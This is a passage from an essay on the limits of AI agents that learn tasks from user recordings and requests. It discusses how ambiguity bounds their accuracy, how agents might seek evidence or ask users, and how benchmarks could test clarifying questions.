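Other errors occur because the recording and the request don't show everything the user wants. Suppose two users make identical recordings of an expense claim and later type identical requests. One never wants to notify the manager, and the other wants to for large amounts. A system with no other information about them has no basis for treating them differently, however capable it is. If 80% of people who make this recording mean "never", a system that must choose one reading can be right for at most 80% of them. With three independent details like this, each with the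 same odds, it could get all three right for at most about half of its users (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

A more capable agent could overcome this limit by finding more evidence. With permission, it might look through the user's earlier claims and find that the manager was notified about every one over $100. It might also find a company policy that settles the question. This would give it some of the knowledge about individual users that the 1993 systems lacked. But there may be no earlier claims, or they may reflect habits the user now wants to change.

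The agent could also ask the user what they meant. A better model should be better at recognizing which details a recording leaves open and which of them matter enough to ask about, but none of these experiments tests this. Instruction Agent may request help when it can't recover from a failed step, but an ambiguous step usually doesn't fail. One example in *UI-Mate*, a visa application, came from a benchmark that required the agent to consult the user, but the team removed that requirement.

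The benchmarks would have to change to measure how well an agent works out what the user meant. Automatic checks need a definite right answer, so the request usually contains all the information the agent needs to reach it. A suitable test would pair the same recording and request with users who meant different things, let the agent ask them questions, and count both unnecessary questions and wrong guesses.
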